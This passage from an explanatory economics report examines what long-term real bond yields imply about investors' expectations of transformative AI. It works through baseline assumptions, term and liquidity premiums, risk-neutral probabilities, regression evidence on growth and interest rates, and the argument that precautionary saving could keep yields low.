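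chance of arrival ≈ 1 − exp(−T × (yield − baseline yield))

In March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real yield was 2.75%. If the baseline was 1.6%, the difference is 1.15 percentage points, and the chance of arrival by early 2056 is 1 − exp(−30 × 0.0115), or about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for two other baselines and for the yield of 3.19% in late November 2026. The probabilities in this section are this report's calculations, not Halperin's.

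| Assumed baseline | Origin of the baseline | Chance within 30 years if the yield is 2.75% | Chance within 30 years if the yield is 3.19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Chow and colleagues' model without AI | about zero | 11% |
| 1.6% | actual yield at the end of 2022 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.7% | average actual yield in 2022 | 46% | 53% |

The same yield is thus compatible with almost no chance of transformative AI or with nearly even odds, depending on the assumed baseline, which nobody can observe. Over 30 years, lowering that baseline by one percentage point cuts the implied chance of no arrival by about a quarter.

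### The missing baseline

Lenders to risky borrowers do a similar calculation, but they can observe their baseline. A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's failure to repay, and its yearly price is called the spread. To correct government bond yields for default risk, Chow and colleagues convert spreads into default probabilities with the formula 1 − exp(−S × T/(1 − R)), where S is the spread, T the number of years, and R the share of their money that lenders recover after a default. They set R to 60%, so a spread of one percentage point implies a 22% chance of default over ten years. If R is zero, the formula is the same as the one for AI.

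A credit spread isolates default risk because investors can compare a risky borrower's debt with debt that is almost sure to be repaid. No such comparison exists for transformative AI, since extinction or explosive growth would reduce the value of every bond's payments. Investors therefore have to estimate what yields would be without the prospect of transformative AI from a model or from past yields, and both are unreliable.

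The model's baseline of 2.8% follows from its assumptions about impatience, θ and ordinary growth. If investors saw no chance of transformative AI at the end of 2022, that baseline was already 1.2 points too high then. Using a past yield as the baseline instead shows only how much the probability has risen since that date. If investors already saw a 10% chance at the end of 2022, the true baseline was below that date's yield of 1.6%, and a yield of 2.75% implies a 36% chance instead of 29%. Using a past yield also assumes that nothing else has moved yields since, although government deficits and monetary policy may have done so.

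Economists who estimate the natural rate of interest face a related problem. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) compare four statistical models that use TIPS prices to estimate the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four remove the term premium, and two also remove the extra yield investors want for holding bonds that are hard to sell. The four estimates typically span about a percentage point, enough to move the implied 30-year chance of AI from zero to 26%. They agree much better on changes, with each rising about a point from its low in 2020 or 2021 to 2025. But even a perfect estimate of the natural rate could not serve as the baseline, because it would include whatever investors expect from AI.

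Milder AI can also move the baseline, which excludes only the effects of transformative AI. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) modelled several such effects in June 2026. In one scenario, AI permanently raises growth by a modest amount, and the natural rate rises. In another, automation shifts income away from workers, consumer spending falls short, and further automation becomes unprofitable. The natural rate in this scenario rises at first but later falls below its pre-AI level. Which scenario is closer to the truth depends partly on how much AI profits rely on consumer demand, which nobody knows yet. The right baseline for 2026 could therefore be higher or lower than the one for 2022.

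Chow and colleagues also tried a method that needs no baseline, fitting a straight line to past real yields and the growth that followed. For the 10-year US real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. For the British yield of −0.2%, it predicts 0.7%. They warned that this takes the statistical results "far too seriously". The line is based on decades of ordinary growth, so it may not hold for growth of 30%. It also gives a single growth rate rather than a probability, and it cannot account for fear of extinction.

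### Other assumptions that change the answer

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline of 1.6%, the 29% figure would depend on what AI does after it arrives. The shortcut assumes that payments after arrival are worthless. If they keep some value, the same yield implies a higher chance of arrival. The next table gives the chance of arrival within 30 years that fits a yield of 2.75%, using the full sum over arrival dates and assuming the same arrival probability in every year.

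| Assumed effect of AI | θ | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Later payments are worthless (the shortcut) | any | 29% |
| Growth of 30% a year, 15% chance of extinction | 2 | 31% |
| Growth of 30% a year, 15% chance of extinction | 1 | 32% |
| Growth of 30% a year, 15% chance of extinction | 0.5 | 37% |
| Growth of 7.4% a year, 1% chance of extinction | 1 | 53% |
| Growth of 3.4% a year, 1% chance of extinction | 1 | 97% |

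The assumed growth rate has by far the largest effect on the implied probability. Investors who thought AI would raise growth only to 3.4% a year could be nearly certain that it was coming and still accept a yield of 2.75%.

The table shows θ having little effect at 30% growth only because it holds the baseline fixed. Under the Ramsey rule, with impatience of 1% and ordinary growth of 1.8%, the baseline is 1.9% when θ is 0.5 and 4.6% when θ is 2. A yield of 2.75% implies a 28% chance of transformative AI with the first baseline, but it is far below the second, so no probability fits. Chow and colleagues' estimates of θ from bond yields and growth forecasts average 0.53, which favours the lower baseline, but they vary widely.

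A change in the term premium can look like a change in beliefs about AI. If a higher term premium accounted for half a point of the 1.15 points between yield and baseline, the shortcut's probability would fall from 29% to 18%. If a liquidity premium accounted for 0.2 points instead, it would fall to 25%. Only changes in these premiums matter when the baseline is a past TIPS yield, which already contained them, but their full size matters when the baseline comes from a model without premiums. The guarantee that holders get back at least their original principal has the opposite effect, since it makes TIPS slightly more valuable and lowers their yield, though it only matters if prices fall over the bond's life, which is unlikely over 30 years.

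Taxes also affect the implied probability. American investors who hold TIPS in taxable accounts owe federal income tax each year on the interest and on the inflation adjustment to their principal, although they don't receive the adjustment until the bond matures or they sell it. For someone taxed at 25%, an extra percentage point of yield adds only 0.75 points to the return after tax. If such investors set the price of TIPS, the 1.15 points shrink to 0.86 and the implied chance of AI falls to 23%. Pension funds generally pay no such tax, so the size of the correction depends on whose trading sets the price.

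### Actual and risk-adjusted probabilities

A bond's price weights each possible future by marginal utility as well as by probability. Economists call the resulting weights risk-adjusted, or risk-neutral, probabilities, and they can differ greatly from the probabilities investors believe.

The bond priced earlier under Cotra's 2022 forecast shows how large the difference is. Of its $18.40 price, $16.00 came from futures without AI and $2.40 from futures with aligned AI.

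| Future by the end of 2052 | Actual probability | Risk-adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 37% | 87% |
| Aligned AI | 54% | 13% |
| Extinction | 9% | 0% |

Investors in this example think AI will probably arrive, yet futures without it have 87% of the weight in the price. Recovering the actual probabilities requires dividing each weight by the marginal utility in that future and rescaling the results. To do this, one must know θ and how rich people would be after AI arrived. The division fails for extinction, where both the weight and the marginal utility are zero. The inversion formula makes the simplest correction, by assuming that extra consumption has its ordinary value until AI arrives and none afterwards.

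Betting markets would not remove this difficulty. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, Halperin complains that no long-horizon prediction market on advanced AI exists. The best he had found was a bet on the exchange Kalshi about whether an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. He does not count forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, because their users have no money at stake.

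A long-term contract would solve the baseline problem, since traders could compare its price with that of a safe bond maturing on the same day. But the comparison would give a risk-adjusted probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2052 if transformative AI has arrived by then. In the example above, the chance of arrival is 63%, but the contract would cost only 13% as much as a safe bond paying $1 on that date. The price would be this low because the contract pays only if its buyers are already rich, when an extra dollar is worth less to them.

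### What several maturities could add

A single yield cannot show which kind of transformative AI investors expect, if any. With a baseline of 1.6% and θ = 1, a yield of 2.75% fits either a 29% chance of extinction within 30 years or a 33% chance of explosive growth with no risk of extinction. It also fits no transformative AI, if people expect ordinary growth to be about 3% a year instead of 1.8%. Andrews and Farboodi face the same ambiguity when they interpret changes in yields around AI model releases. Their model translates the average fall in yields into either a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth or a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

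A single yield also cannot show when investors expect AI to arrive. A 29% chance of extinction by 2056 could be spread evenly over the 30 years, or fall entirely within the first five years or the last five. The price of a 30-year bond would be the same in all three cases.

Yields at several maturities can help estimate when investors expect AI to arrive. If an m-year bond yields yₘ and an n-year bond yields yₙ, the forward rate for the years between them is (n × yₙ − m × yₘ)/(n − m). By the shortcut, the forward rate minus its baseline is roughly the yearly probability of arrival in those years. In late November 2026, the 10-year real yield was 2.78% and the 30-year yield was 3.19%, so the forward rate for the last 20 years was about 3.4%. If the baseline was 1.6% at every maturity, this implies an 11% chance of arrival in the first ten years and, if AI doesn't arrive by then, a 30% chance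 in the next 20. At the end of 2022, both yields and the forward rate were 1.6%, so there was no sign that investors thought AI more likely to arrive in the later decades than in the first.

The assumption of a flat baseline is doubtful, however, because investors usually want a larger term premium on longer bonds. If the premium accounted for the 0.6-point gap between the 10-year yield and the later forward rate, the implied yearly chance of AI would be the same in both periods. If investors thought AI was most likely to cause extinction between 2032 and 2036, forward rates would be higher for those years than before or after. Such a hump would be more informative than the gap, because the ordinary influences on yields are unlikely to produce one far in the future.

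In practice, any such pattern is hard to see in forward rates. The effect of possible explosive growth builds gradually with the horizon. If aligned AI has a 5% chance of arriving every year, it adds only 1.1 points to the forward rate one year ahead, 3.4 points five years ahead and 4.4 points ten years ahead. Forward rates also magnify small errors. The rate for years 20 to 30 is three times the 30-year yield minus twice the 20-year yield, so a distortion of 0.2 points in the 30-year yield becomes 0.6 points in the forward rate. Christensen and Rudebusch write that the use of such rates is "greatly complicated" by changing term and liquidity premiums. US real yields stop at 30 years, so no forward rate covers the decades after that.

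Ignoring a bond's maturity can lead to much stronger conclusions than the data support. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real interest rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years. But someone who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2035 could still lend for one year at 1.2%, since the loan would be repaid long before then. The paper also cites a 30-year real rate of 1.6%, which covers the right period, but with a baseline of 0.7%, that rate implies a 24% chance of transformative AI within 30 years.

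### What yields can still rule out

Chow and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the market's exact forecast, and Halperin called the method a "gut check" in the Mercatus Center interview. Their narrower claim is that markets reject arrival within ten years. One way to test it is to calculate how low the baseline would have to be for a given forecast to fit the yields of late November 2026.

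| Forecast | Bond | Extra yield | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% within five years, same yearly chance afterwards | 30-year | 13.0 points | −9.8% |
| 50% within ten years, same yearly chance afterwards | 30-year | 6.5 points | −3.3% |
| 50% within ten years, no chance afterwards | 30-year | 2.3 points | 0.9% |
| 50% within ten years | 10-year | 4.5 points | −1.7% |
| 20% within ten years | 10-year | 1.5 points | 1.3% |

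The first two extra yields are from Chow and colleagues. The others use the same model's assumptions and a constant yearly chance for the first ten years. For comparison, the US 30-year real yield was −0.4% at the start of 2022, and the 10-year real yield was below −1% that March. Britain sold a 50-year bond at a yield of −2.4% in 2021.

A baseline of −9.8% is not credible, so investors clearly do not put even odds on AI arriving within five years. The case against a ten-year timeline is weaker but still strong. If the yearly chance of AI stays the same after the first decade, the baseline would have to be almost a percentage point lower than the yield on the British bond. If AI either arrives within ten years or never does, a 30-year bond cannot rule out the forecast, because it would need a baseline of 0.9%, which is ordinary. The 10-year bond is a better test in that case, because it would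 need a baseline of −1.7%, lower than the yields of early 2022, when monetary policy was still very loose.

A 20% chance of arrival within ten years easily passes the test, as does a high chance over a longer period. With a baseline of −0.4%, the 30-year yield of 3.19% implies a 66% chance of arrival by 2056. Yields are therefore much stronger evidence against high confidence in very early AI than against a substantial chance of it or a good chance of later arrival.

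This bound also assumes that people who expect transformative AI want to save less. In the model whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, AI slightly lowers yields at all maturities, even if people adopt it very quickly. In that model, an investor could expect early AI at any of the yields above.

### AI's abilities and its economic effects

Bond yields reflect when investors expect AI to change consumption or survival, not when they expect it to reach a given level of ability. Even an AI that outperformed experts at every intellectual task would have little effect on long-term yields if investors thought it would take decades to make people much richer.

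In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin discusses the gap between AI's strong benchmark results and its limited economic effects, and the bottlenecks that could slow growth. He told the Mercatus Center in 2026 that AI companies could make a lot of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s without growth coming near 30% in the next five years. He still thought growth could accelerate rapidly later if AI came close to automating all human labour.

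A delay between AI reaching the relevant ability and affecting growth and extinction risk can change the implied timeline considerably. If growth of 30% and the risk of extinction begin as soon as AI arrives, a yield of 2.75% with a baseline of 1.6% implies a 32% chance that AI arrives within 30 years. If they begin ten years after AI reaches the relevant ability, the same yield implies a 47% chance that it reaches that ability within 30 years. Investors could therefore share a forecaster's view of when AI will match human abilities and still accept much lower yields than the forecaster would expect.

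## Evidence that real rates rise with expected growth and with the risk of death

All the calculations so far assume that people save less, and so drive real rates up, when they expect to be much richer or doubt that they will survive. Economists have tested the growth assumption many times and disagree about the result. There is less evidence on the risk of death, and all of it concerns risks to individuals or disasters short of extinction.

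### Why real rates are hard to measure

Investors have traded inflation-linked bonds for only a few decades, so for earlier periods economists have to estimate the inflation that lenders expected, usually by forecasting it from past inflation. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, did this for 17 countries, in some cases back to the early 1800s. For each year, they used the previous 30 years of data to estimate how closely each year's inflation followed the last, then projected inflation one year ahead. Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017), in *Why so low for so long?*, applied a similar formula to 19 countries since 1870, but projected ten years ahead to match the life of a 10-year bond.

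Such a formula misses any turning point in inflation that lenders expected. Suppose inflation is usually 2% but has jumped to 10%, and the formula closes a tenth of the gap each year, the slowest pace that Borio and colleagues allowed. It then predicts average inflation of 6.7% over the next ten years. If lenders instead trusted the central bank to restore 2% within a year, the estimated real rate is almost five percentage points too low. An error that large can easily hide the effect of a one-point change in growth.

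Lenders also wanted extra interest on old government bonds because governments might default. The economic historian Paul Schmelzing estimated that real rates have declined steadily over several centuries. Chow and colleagues point out that these estimates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders probably feared that governments would not repay. Part of the long decline may therefore have occurred because governments became less likely to default.

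### Inflation-linked yields and later growth

Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds to avoid estimating expected inflation. They compared the yield on the last trading day of each year with average GDP growth over the life of the bond. Their data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 years in the four countries together, and over 15 and 20 years in Britain and the United States.

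The charts look more convincing than they should, because neighbouring points share most of their data. Growth from 2000 to 2009 and growth from 2001 to 2010 have nine years in common. The data end in 2022, so they contain only two separate decades each for the United States and Australia and three each for Britain and Canada. That makes ten in all, and these economies often boom and slump together. The comparison also uses actual growth in place of the growth investors expected, so it assumes their forecasts were roughly right.

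To get a larger sample, Chow and colleagues compared nominal yields with later nominal GDP growth in 39 countries, using data from as early as 1954. They again found a positive relationship, but considered it much weaker evidence. Inflation is part of both measures, so they could rise together even if real rates were unrelated to real growth.

### Survey forecasts of growth

A more direct test uses forecasts made at the time. Chow and colleagues used surveys covering 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters on growth and inflation over the next ten years. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, they took the 10-year yield on those bonds as the real rate. For the wider sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the 10-year nominal yield. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk from both measures.

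They then fitted a straight line, real rate = α + β × expected growth, with no other variables. β is how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else disturbs the relationship, β equals θ. They fitted the line once to the levels of both variables and three times to changes over different periods. The table gives β from their November 2023 paper.

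| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change since the last survey | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

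All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one (the 0.28) are statistically significant at the 5% level. The twelve estimates from changes average 0.53, so a one-point rise in expected growth goes with a rise of about half a point in the real rate.

The changes are better evidence than the levels. If an estimate of default risk is always two percentage points too high for some country, the error distorts the level of its real rate but not the change. Comparing changes also removes any steady trend that all the countries share, which matters because growth forecasts and real rates could both have drifted down for unrelated reasons.

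Chow and colleagues probably correct too much for default. When insurance against default costs one percentage point a year, they subtract about 2.2 points from the yield, although about one point would compensate investors at the recovery rate they assume. They report that the results remain significant and in the same direction when they subtract only the insurance cost, so the sign of β is more secure than its size.

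Expected growth also explains little of the variation in rates. It accounts for 21% to 27% of the differences in the level of inflation-linked yields, about 1% in the wider sample, and 1% to 10% of the changes in rates.

The regressions also don't show that expected growth causes the movement in rates. A financial panic, for instance, could lower growth forecasts and also lower yields by sending investors into safe bonds. To rule this out, economists need news about future growth that affects interest rates only through expected growth. Patents are a candidate, since a valuable invention may raise productivity years later but changes little at first. *Patents, News, and Business Cycles* uses patent applications in this way and finds that consumption rises well before productivity does, as consumption smoothing would predict.

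Chow and colleagues planned a similar test for real rates. Their November 2023 introduction says that patent shocks confirm the link, but the section for those results is marked "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 revision, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, says that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term real rates. The survey regressions alone support only the claim that the two move together.

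### Studies that find little or no link

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the link between growth and real rates is much weaker than economists usually assume. They averaged US growth and short-term real rates over each business cycle, from one peak to the next. Over the seven cycles that ended between 1969 and 2007, the correlation was −0.40, so faster growth went with lower rates. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and −1 that one always fell as the other rose.)

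The negative correlation depends heavily on one cycle, which ended in 1981 after little more than a year. During that cycle, the Federal Reserve kept interest rates very high to fight inflation, and growth was weak. Without it, the correlation is +0.32. The negative correlation may therefore reflect the short-run effect of monetary policy rather than the long-run effect of growth.

But the sign of the correlation is just as fragile in longer data. Over 29 US cycles since 1869, Hamilton and colleagues found a correlation of +0.23, which became −0.23 when they removed the two cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948. Across countries, the correlation was positive in every period they tried, but for 1984 to 2014 it turned negative when they left out Australia. The relationship is weak at best if one or two observations can reverse it, although averages of short-term rates are a poor test of a theory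 about long-term yields.

Borio and colleagues found no relationship between growth and real rates over the full period since 1870, although over roughly the last 30 years of their data, faster growth went with higher real rates, as the theory predicts. They used 10-year yields, so the choice of short-term rates cannot explain their result. They say that a 2017 draft by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West on the United States from 1890 to 2015 also found little support for a link with growth.

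The disagreement is therefore mostly about the period before the mid-1980s. Nearly all the inflation-linked yields that Chow and colleagues use come from the decades in which Borio and colleagues also find a positive relationship. The link may always have existed, but bad estimates of expected inflation and default risk may hide it in older data. Borio and colleagues' main regressions also use each year's actual growth, whereas a 10-year yield should depend on the growth people expect over the next ten years.

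The other possibility is that the recent pattern is partly a coincidence. Growth and real rates both fell after the mid-1980s, but so did the relative price of machinery, while life expectancy and inequality rose. Almost any of these trends could appear to explain the fall in rates. The survey regressions are evidence against pure coincidence, because growth forecasts and real rates also move together from one survey to the next, but they cannot show that the same relationship held in 1900.

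Borio and colleagues attribute much of the long swings in real rates to monetary policy. Real rates shifted when countries moved between systems such as the gold standard and inflation targeting. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, describes a possible mechanism. People form expectations from the inflation they have lived through and do not foresee that today's real rates will reverse, so long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones. If this is right, using yields on bonds with maturities of ten years or more does not remove the influence of central banks.

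Recent studies attribute only part of the fall in rates to growth. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, attributes a fall of about five percentage points in the natural rate over half a century mainly to changes in the supply of capital, and also to changes in demand for it. That fall is larger than the three points that Cotra's 2022 forecast would add to a 30-year yield. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, attribute 35% of the US decline to "pure discounting", which is similar to people becoming more patient, and the rest to changes in expected growth and uncertainty. The fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI model releases is also inconclusive, because investors may have been lowering their growth forecasts.

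### The risk of death

The evidence on death comes mainly from studies of people whose chances of survival changed, or who learned something new about them. Chow and colleagues review several. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler could measure the effects of a new AIDS therapy in Malawi because it became available at different times in different places. Where people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

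The information experiment is the cleaner test because correcting a belief changes what people expect without changing their health. AIDS treatment also makes people healthier, so they may save more because they can work and earn more.

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But the disease also disables people before it kills them, so a degree would pay off over fewer working years even if they lived as long as everyone else.

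These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less, but they do not measure the effect on interest rates. One household is too small to move the rate, and a country's rate may hardly move if foreigners lend more when its own people save less. A fall in investment can go with a high interest rate, if savings are scarce, or with a low one, if people see fewer worthwhile projects.

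Extinction also differs from an individual's death because it leaves no heirs to save for, whereas someone who expects to die young may still save for their children. Extinction risk could therefore reduce saving more than studies of individuals' risk of death found, provided that people believe in the risk and act on it.

Data on whole economies provide some evidence that real rates rise with the risk of death. Borio and colleagues found that real rates fell as life expectancy rose, and life expectancy was the only variable related to rates in the predicted direction over their full sample. But life expectancy rose almost continuously, so it would match any long decline in rates. The Ramsey rule also predicts only a small effect. In a population of constant size, a rise in life expectancy from 50 to 80 lowers the share of people who die each year from 2% to 1.25%, which lowers the real rate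 by 0.75 percentage points.

The Cold War may be a closer parallel, but accounts of the evidence conflict. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues write that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but in their later paper they write that a 1990 survey of 431 Americans found the opposite. The title of the survey study, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, agrees with the post. The paper also reports that, among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving was lower where people feared nuclear war more.

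Even a clear result would not show how extinction risk affects interest rates, because many people would survive a nuclear war in a much poorer world. That prospect encourages precautionary saving, whereas the prospect of extinction discourages saving. No study has measured the effect of extinction risk on interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found "essentially zero" evidence, partly because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed over time.

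### From ordinary growth to 30%

The regression's forecasts show how far the growth data are from the rapid growth that AI might bring. It predicted growth of 2.6% a year from a US yield of 1.6%, and 0.7% from a British yield of −0.2%, so each extra point of yield goes with about one extra point of growth. State Street, an asset manager, put the US 10-year real yield at roughly 1.9% in April 2026, for which the regression predicts growth of 2.9% a year. For the 2.78% yield of late November, it predicts 3.8%. Few investors can have raised their growth forecast for a whole decade by almost a point in seven months, so other influences probably account for much of the rise in yields.

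The line predicts growth of 30% only at a yield of nearly 28%, far above any real rate in the data. The survey regressions have the same limitation, because Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which a country's expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and a move from 2% to 30% is a change of 28 points.

Extrapolating the survey estimates linearly would still give a large effect. If expected growth rose from 2% to 30% for the whole life of the bond, a β of 0.53 would add about 15 percentage points to the yield, and even the lowest estimate, 0.19, would add about five. Chow and colleagues argue that a change this large would outweigh everything else that moves rates. That is plausible, but it assumes that marginal utility would keep falling at the same pace even after people became many times richer than anyone in the data.

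The industrial revolution is the nearest precedent for a large acceleration in growth. It raised growth about tenfold, yet Schmelzing's estimates show real rates falling over the long run. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because growth rose by only one or two percentage points. At a β of 0.53, that would add one point or less to real rates, and the increase could have been hidden by a decline in rates as government debt became safer. Lenders at the time also may not have expected growth to speed up.

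Allowing for uncertainty about AI's arrival makes the effect much smaller than 15 points. The next table repeats the calculation for Cotra's 2022 forecast with lower values of θ, including ones close to the survey estimates. The last column assumes that investors ignore the risk of extinction and treat futures where AI causes it as if AI never arrived, saving accordingly.

| θ | Extra 30-year yield | Extra 30-year yield if fear of extinction does not affect saving |
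|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |

Cotra's forecast still adds about two points with θ near the survey average of 0.53, whether or not fear of extinction affects saving. It adds only one point with the weakest response to growth and none to extinction, and ordinary influences on yields could easily hide an increase that small.

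## Expecting rapid growth and still wanting to save

Expected growth raises real rates only if it makes people less eager to save. In a comment on the original post, the economist Philip Trammell described two beliefs that could keep investors eager to save. They could think that growth will be either very fast or very slow, and save in case it is slow. Or they could be sure of fast growth but expect AI to create such attractive new things to buy that extra money stays valuable. Either belief could keep yields as low as disbelief in AI-driven growth would. Trammell concluded that risk-free rates alone cannot put any upper bound below 100% on the probability investors give to explosive growth.

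These beliefs work even if all investors share them and expect the same fortunes as everyone else. (An investor who expects AI to enrich only other people also has a reason to save.)

### A small chance of poverty

Marginal utility can rise without limit as people become poorer, but it cannot fall below zero as they become richer. People who think they may end up either very rich or very poor therefore save mainly in case they end up poor.

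Suppose investors see a 50% chance that, by the time a bond matures, AI will have made everyone so rich that the bond's payment is worth nothing to them. By itself, this would halve the bond's price. But they also see a 3.3% chance that consumption will be only a quarter of its normal level, meaning its level without AI. If θ is 2, marginal utility in that case is 4², or 16, times normal. Averaged over all three possibilities, it is

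0.5 × 0 + 0.033 × 16 + 0.467 × 1 ≈ 1

The bond therefore has the same price and yield as if investors were certain of ordinary growth. If θ is 1, marginal utility in the bad case is only four times normal, so the chance of poverty must be 16.7% to offset the effect of the chance of vast wealth on the bond's price. In general, if the bad outcome divides consumption by k, the required chance of poverty is the chance of vast wealth divided by (k^θ − 1).

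| Consumption in the bad case | Chance needed if θ = 0.5 | Chance needed if θ = 1 | Chance needed if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Half of normal | impossible | 50% | 17% |
| A quarter of normal | 50% | 17% | 3.3% |
| A tenth of normal | 23% | 5.6% | 0.5% |

"Impossible" means yields would be higher than normal even if every future without vast wealth were bad. American output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression, and a repeat could not offset the effect on yields of a 50% chance of vast wealth at any θ in the table. The losses also have to last until the bond matures. With θ near 0.5, the average of the survey estimates, investors would have to expect ruin or worse in half of all futures.

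The same holds for Cotra's 2022 forecast, which gives transformative AI a 63% chance of arriving within 30 years. If θ is 1, a 19% chance of consumption falling to a quarter of its normal level would cancel the forecast's effect on the 30-year yield. If θ is 2, a 4% chance would be enough. If θ is 0.5, no probability of such a fall, however high, would be enough.

The two effects have to balance fairly exactly. With θ = 2, adding one percentage point to the chance that consumption falls to a quarter of its normal level raises the bond's price by 15%, which lowers a 30-year yield by about half a point. If investors raised their estimate of AI's chances from 10% to 50%, their estimate of the chance of poverty would have to rise from 0.7% to 3.3% to keep the yield unchanged. This could well happen if they saw AI as the cause of both outcomes, but it would be a coincidence if they feared poverty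 for an unrelated reason, such as war. A constant fear of poverty would hide only part of AI's effect, because it lowers the baseline yield too. If investors had always seen a 3.3% chance of poverty, a rise in AI's chances from zero to 50% would still add 1.4 points to the 30-year yield, instead of 2.3.

PIMCO, a large bond investor, writes that AI may lower neutral rates in the medium term by encouraging precautionary saving, even as it raises long-run growth. However, it is describing ordinary economic disruption rather than a future of either explosive growth or ruin.

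### The formula for uncertain growth

Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule that includes uncertainty. If consumption growth follows a bell curve around an average of g, then

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. News that raises both g and Var can lower the real rate. A higher θ makes people respond more to expected growth, but it increases their response to uncertainty proportionally more, because the last term contains θ squared.

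If growth is uncertain only from year to year, good and bad years largely offset each other, so the swings must be very large to offset much of a rise in the real rate. Suppose expected growth rises from 2% to 5% and θ is 1, which adds three points to the real rate. Yearly growth would need a standard deviation of 24 percentage points to cancel that increase.

Uncertainty about the average growth rate over the whole period has a much larger effect, because the errors accumulate. For a bond that matures in n years, the last term becomes ½θ²n × Var, where Var is now the variance of that average. On a 30-year bond, a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points is enough to cancel the three points. Investors with this belief would expect growth of 5% a year but also see a 13% chance that people will be poorer in 30 years than today.

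### Disasters that people survive

The risks of extinction and severe poverty move bond yields in opposite directions. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years adds about 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield. If θ is 1, a 10% chance that people survive on a quarter of normal consumption lowers the yield by about 0.9 points, because the bond's payout would be worth four times as much to them. In the original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that economists expect disasters that impoverish people to lower real rates through precautionary saving.

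An AI catastrophe could kill people, or AI could take control of the economy and leave them alive but poor. Investors who feared AI but were unsure which would happen could therefore leave yields roughly unchanged.

This requires bonds to keep their value in the disaster. Andrews and Farboodi set the same condition when they distinguish such disasters from extinction. Bonds can lose some of their value, however. If consumption falls to a quarter of normal and θ is 1, a bond is still useful as insurance if its holder receives more than a quarter of what the government promised. If θ is 2, the holder needs to receive more than one sixteenth. But a catastrophe that left the US government unable to pay anything would affect the price of its bonds in the same way as extinction.

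### Stagnation and decline

Chow and colleagues tested a milder form of pessimism in the post. They added a yearly chance that growth would stop for good, adding up to 20% by 2053. Under Cotra's forecast, the prospect of AI then raised the 30-year yield by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 without the risk of stagnation. Trammell says in his comment that this offsets most of AI's effect, but by the post's figures about two thirds of the effect remains.

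Stagnation is a weak test of Trammell's objection because it does not make anyone poorer than they are today. If growth stopped tomorrow, people in 30 years would have today's consumption instead of 1.71 times as much. With θ = 1, the value the post uses, their marginal utility would be 1.71 times normal, compared with four times normal if consumption fell to a quarter of its normal level. Even if growth stopped immediately in every future without AI, Cotra's forecast would add more than a percentage point to the yield. Part of the reduction in Chow and colleagues' test is probably not due to precautionary saving, since an economy that has permanently stopped growing cannot later have an AI boom.

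One of the post's authors replied to Trammell, agreeing that real rates are consistent with some probability of transformative AI and a possibly smaller probability of "a second dark age". The author thought a dark age unlikely and asked what could cause one, suggesting a sudden shortage of new ideas or an unexpectedly fast fall in birth rates. Another comment pointed out that some people take stagnation seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill has given it a 35% chance of being humanity's long-run future, while the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance at 5%.

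However, these forecasts are for stagnation, and it would take a lasting collapse in living standards to cancel AI's effect on yields. The author's examples would also cause only stagnation or slow decline. AI itself is a more plausible cause of a collapse, for instance through a war or through people losing control of the economy. Investors who take explosive growth seriously may take these dangers seriously too, so the reply is more convincing about the world in general than about the investors whose beliefs are in question.

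### New things to buy

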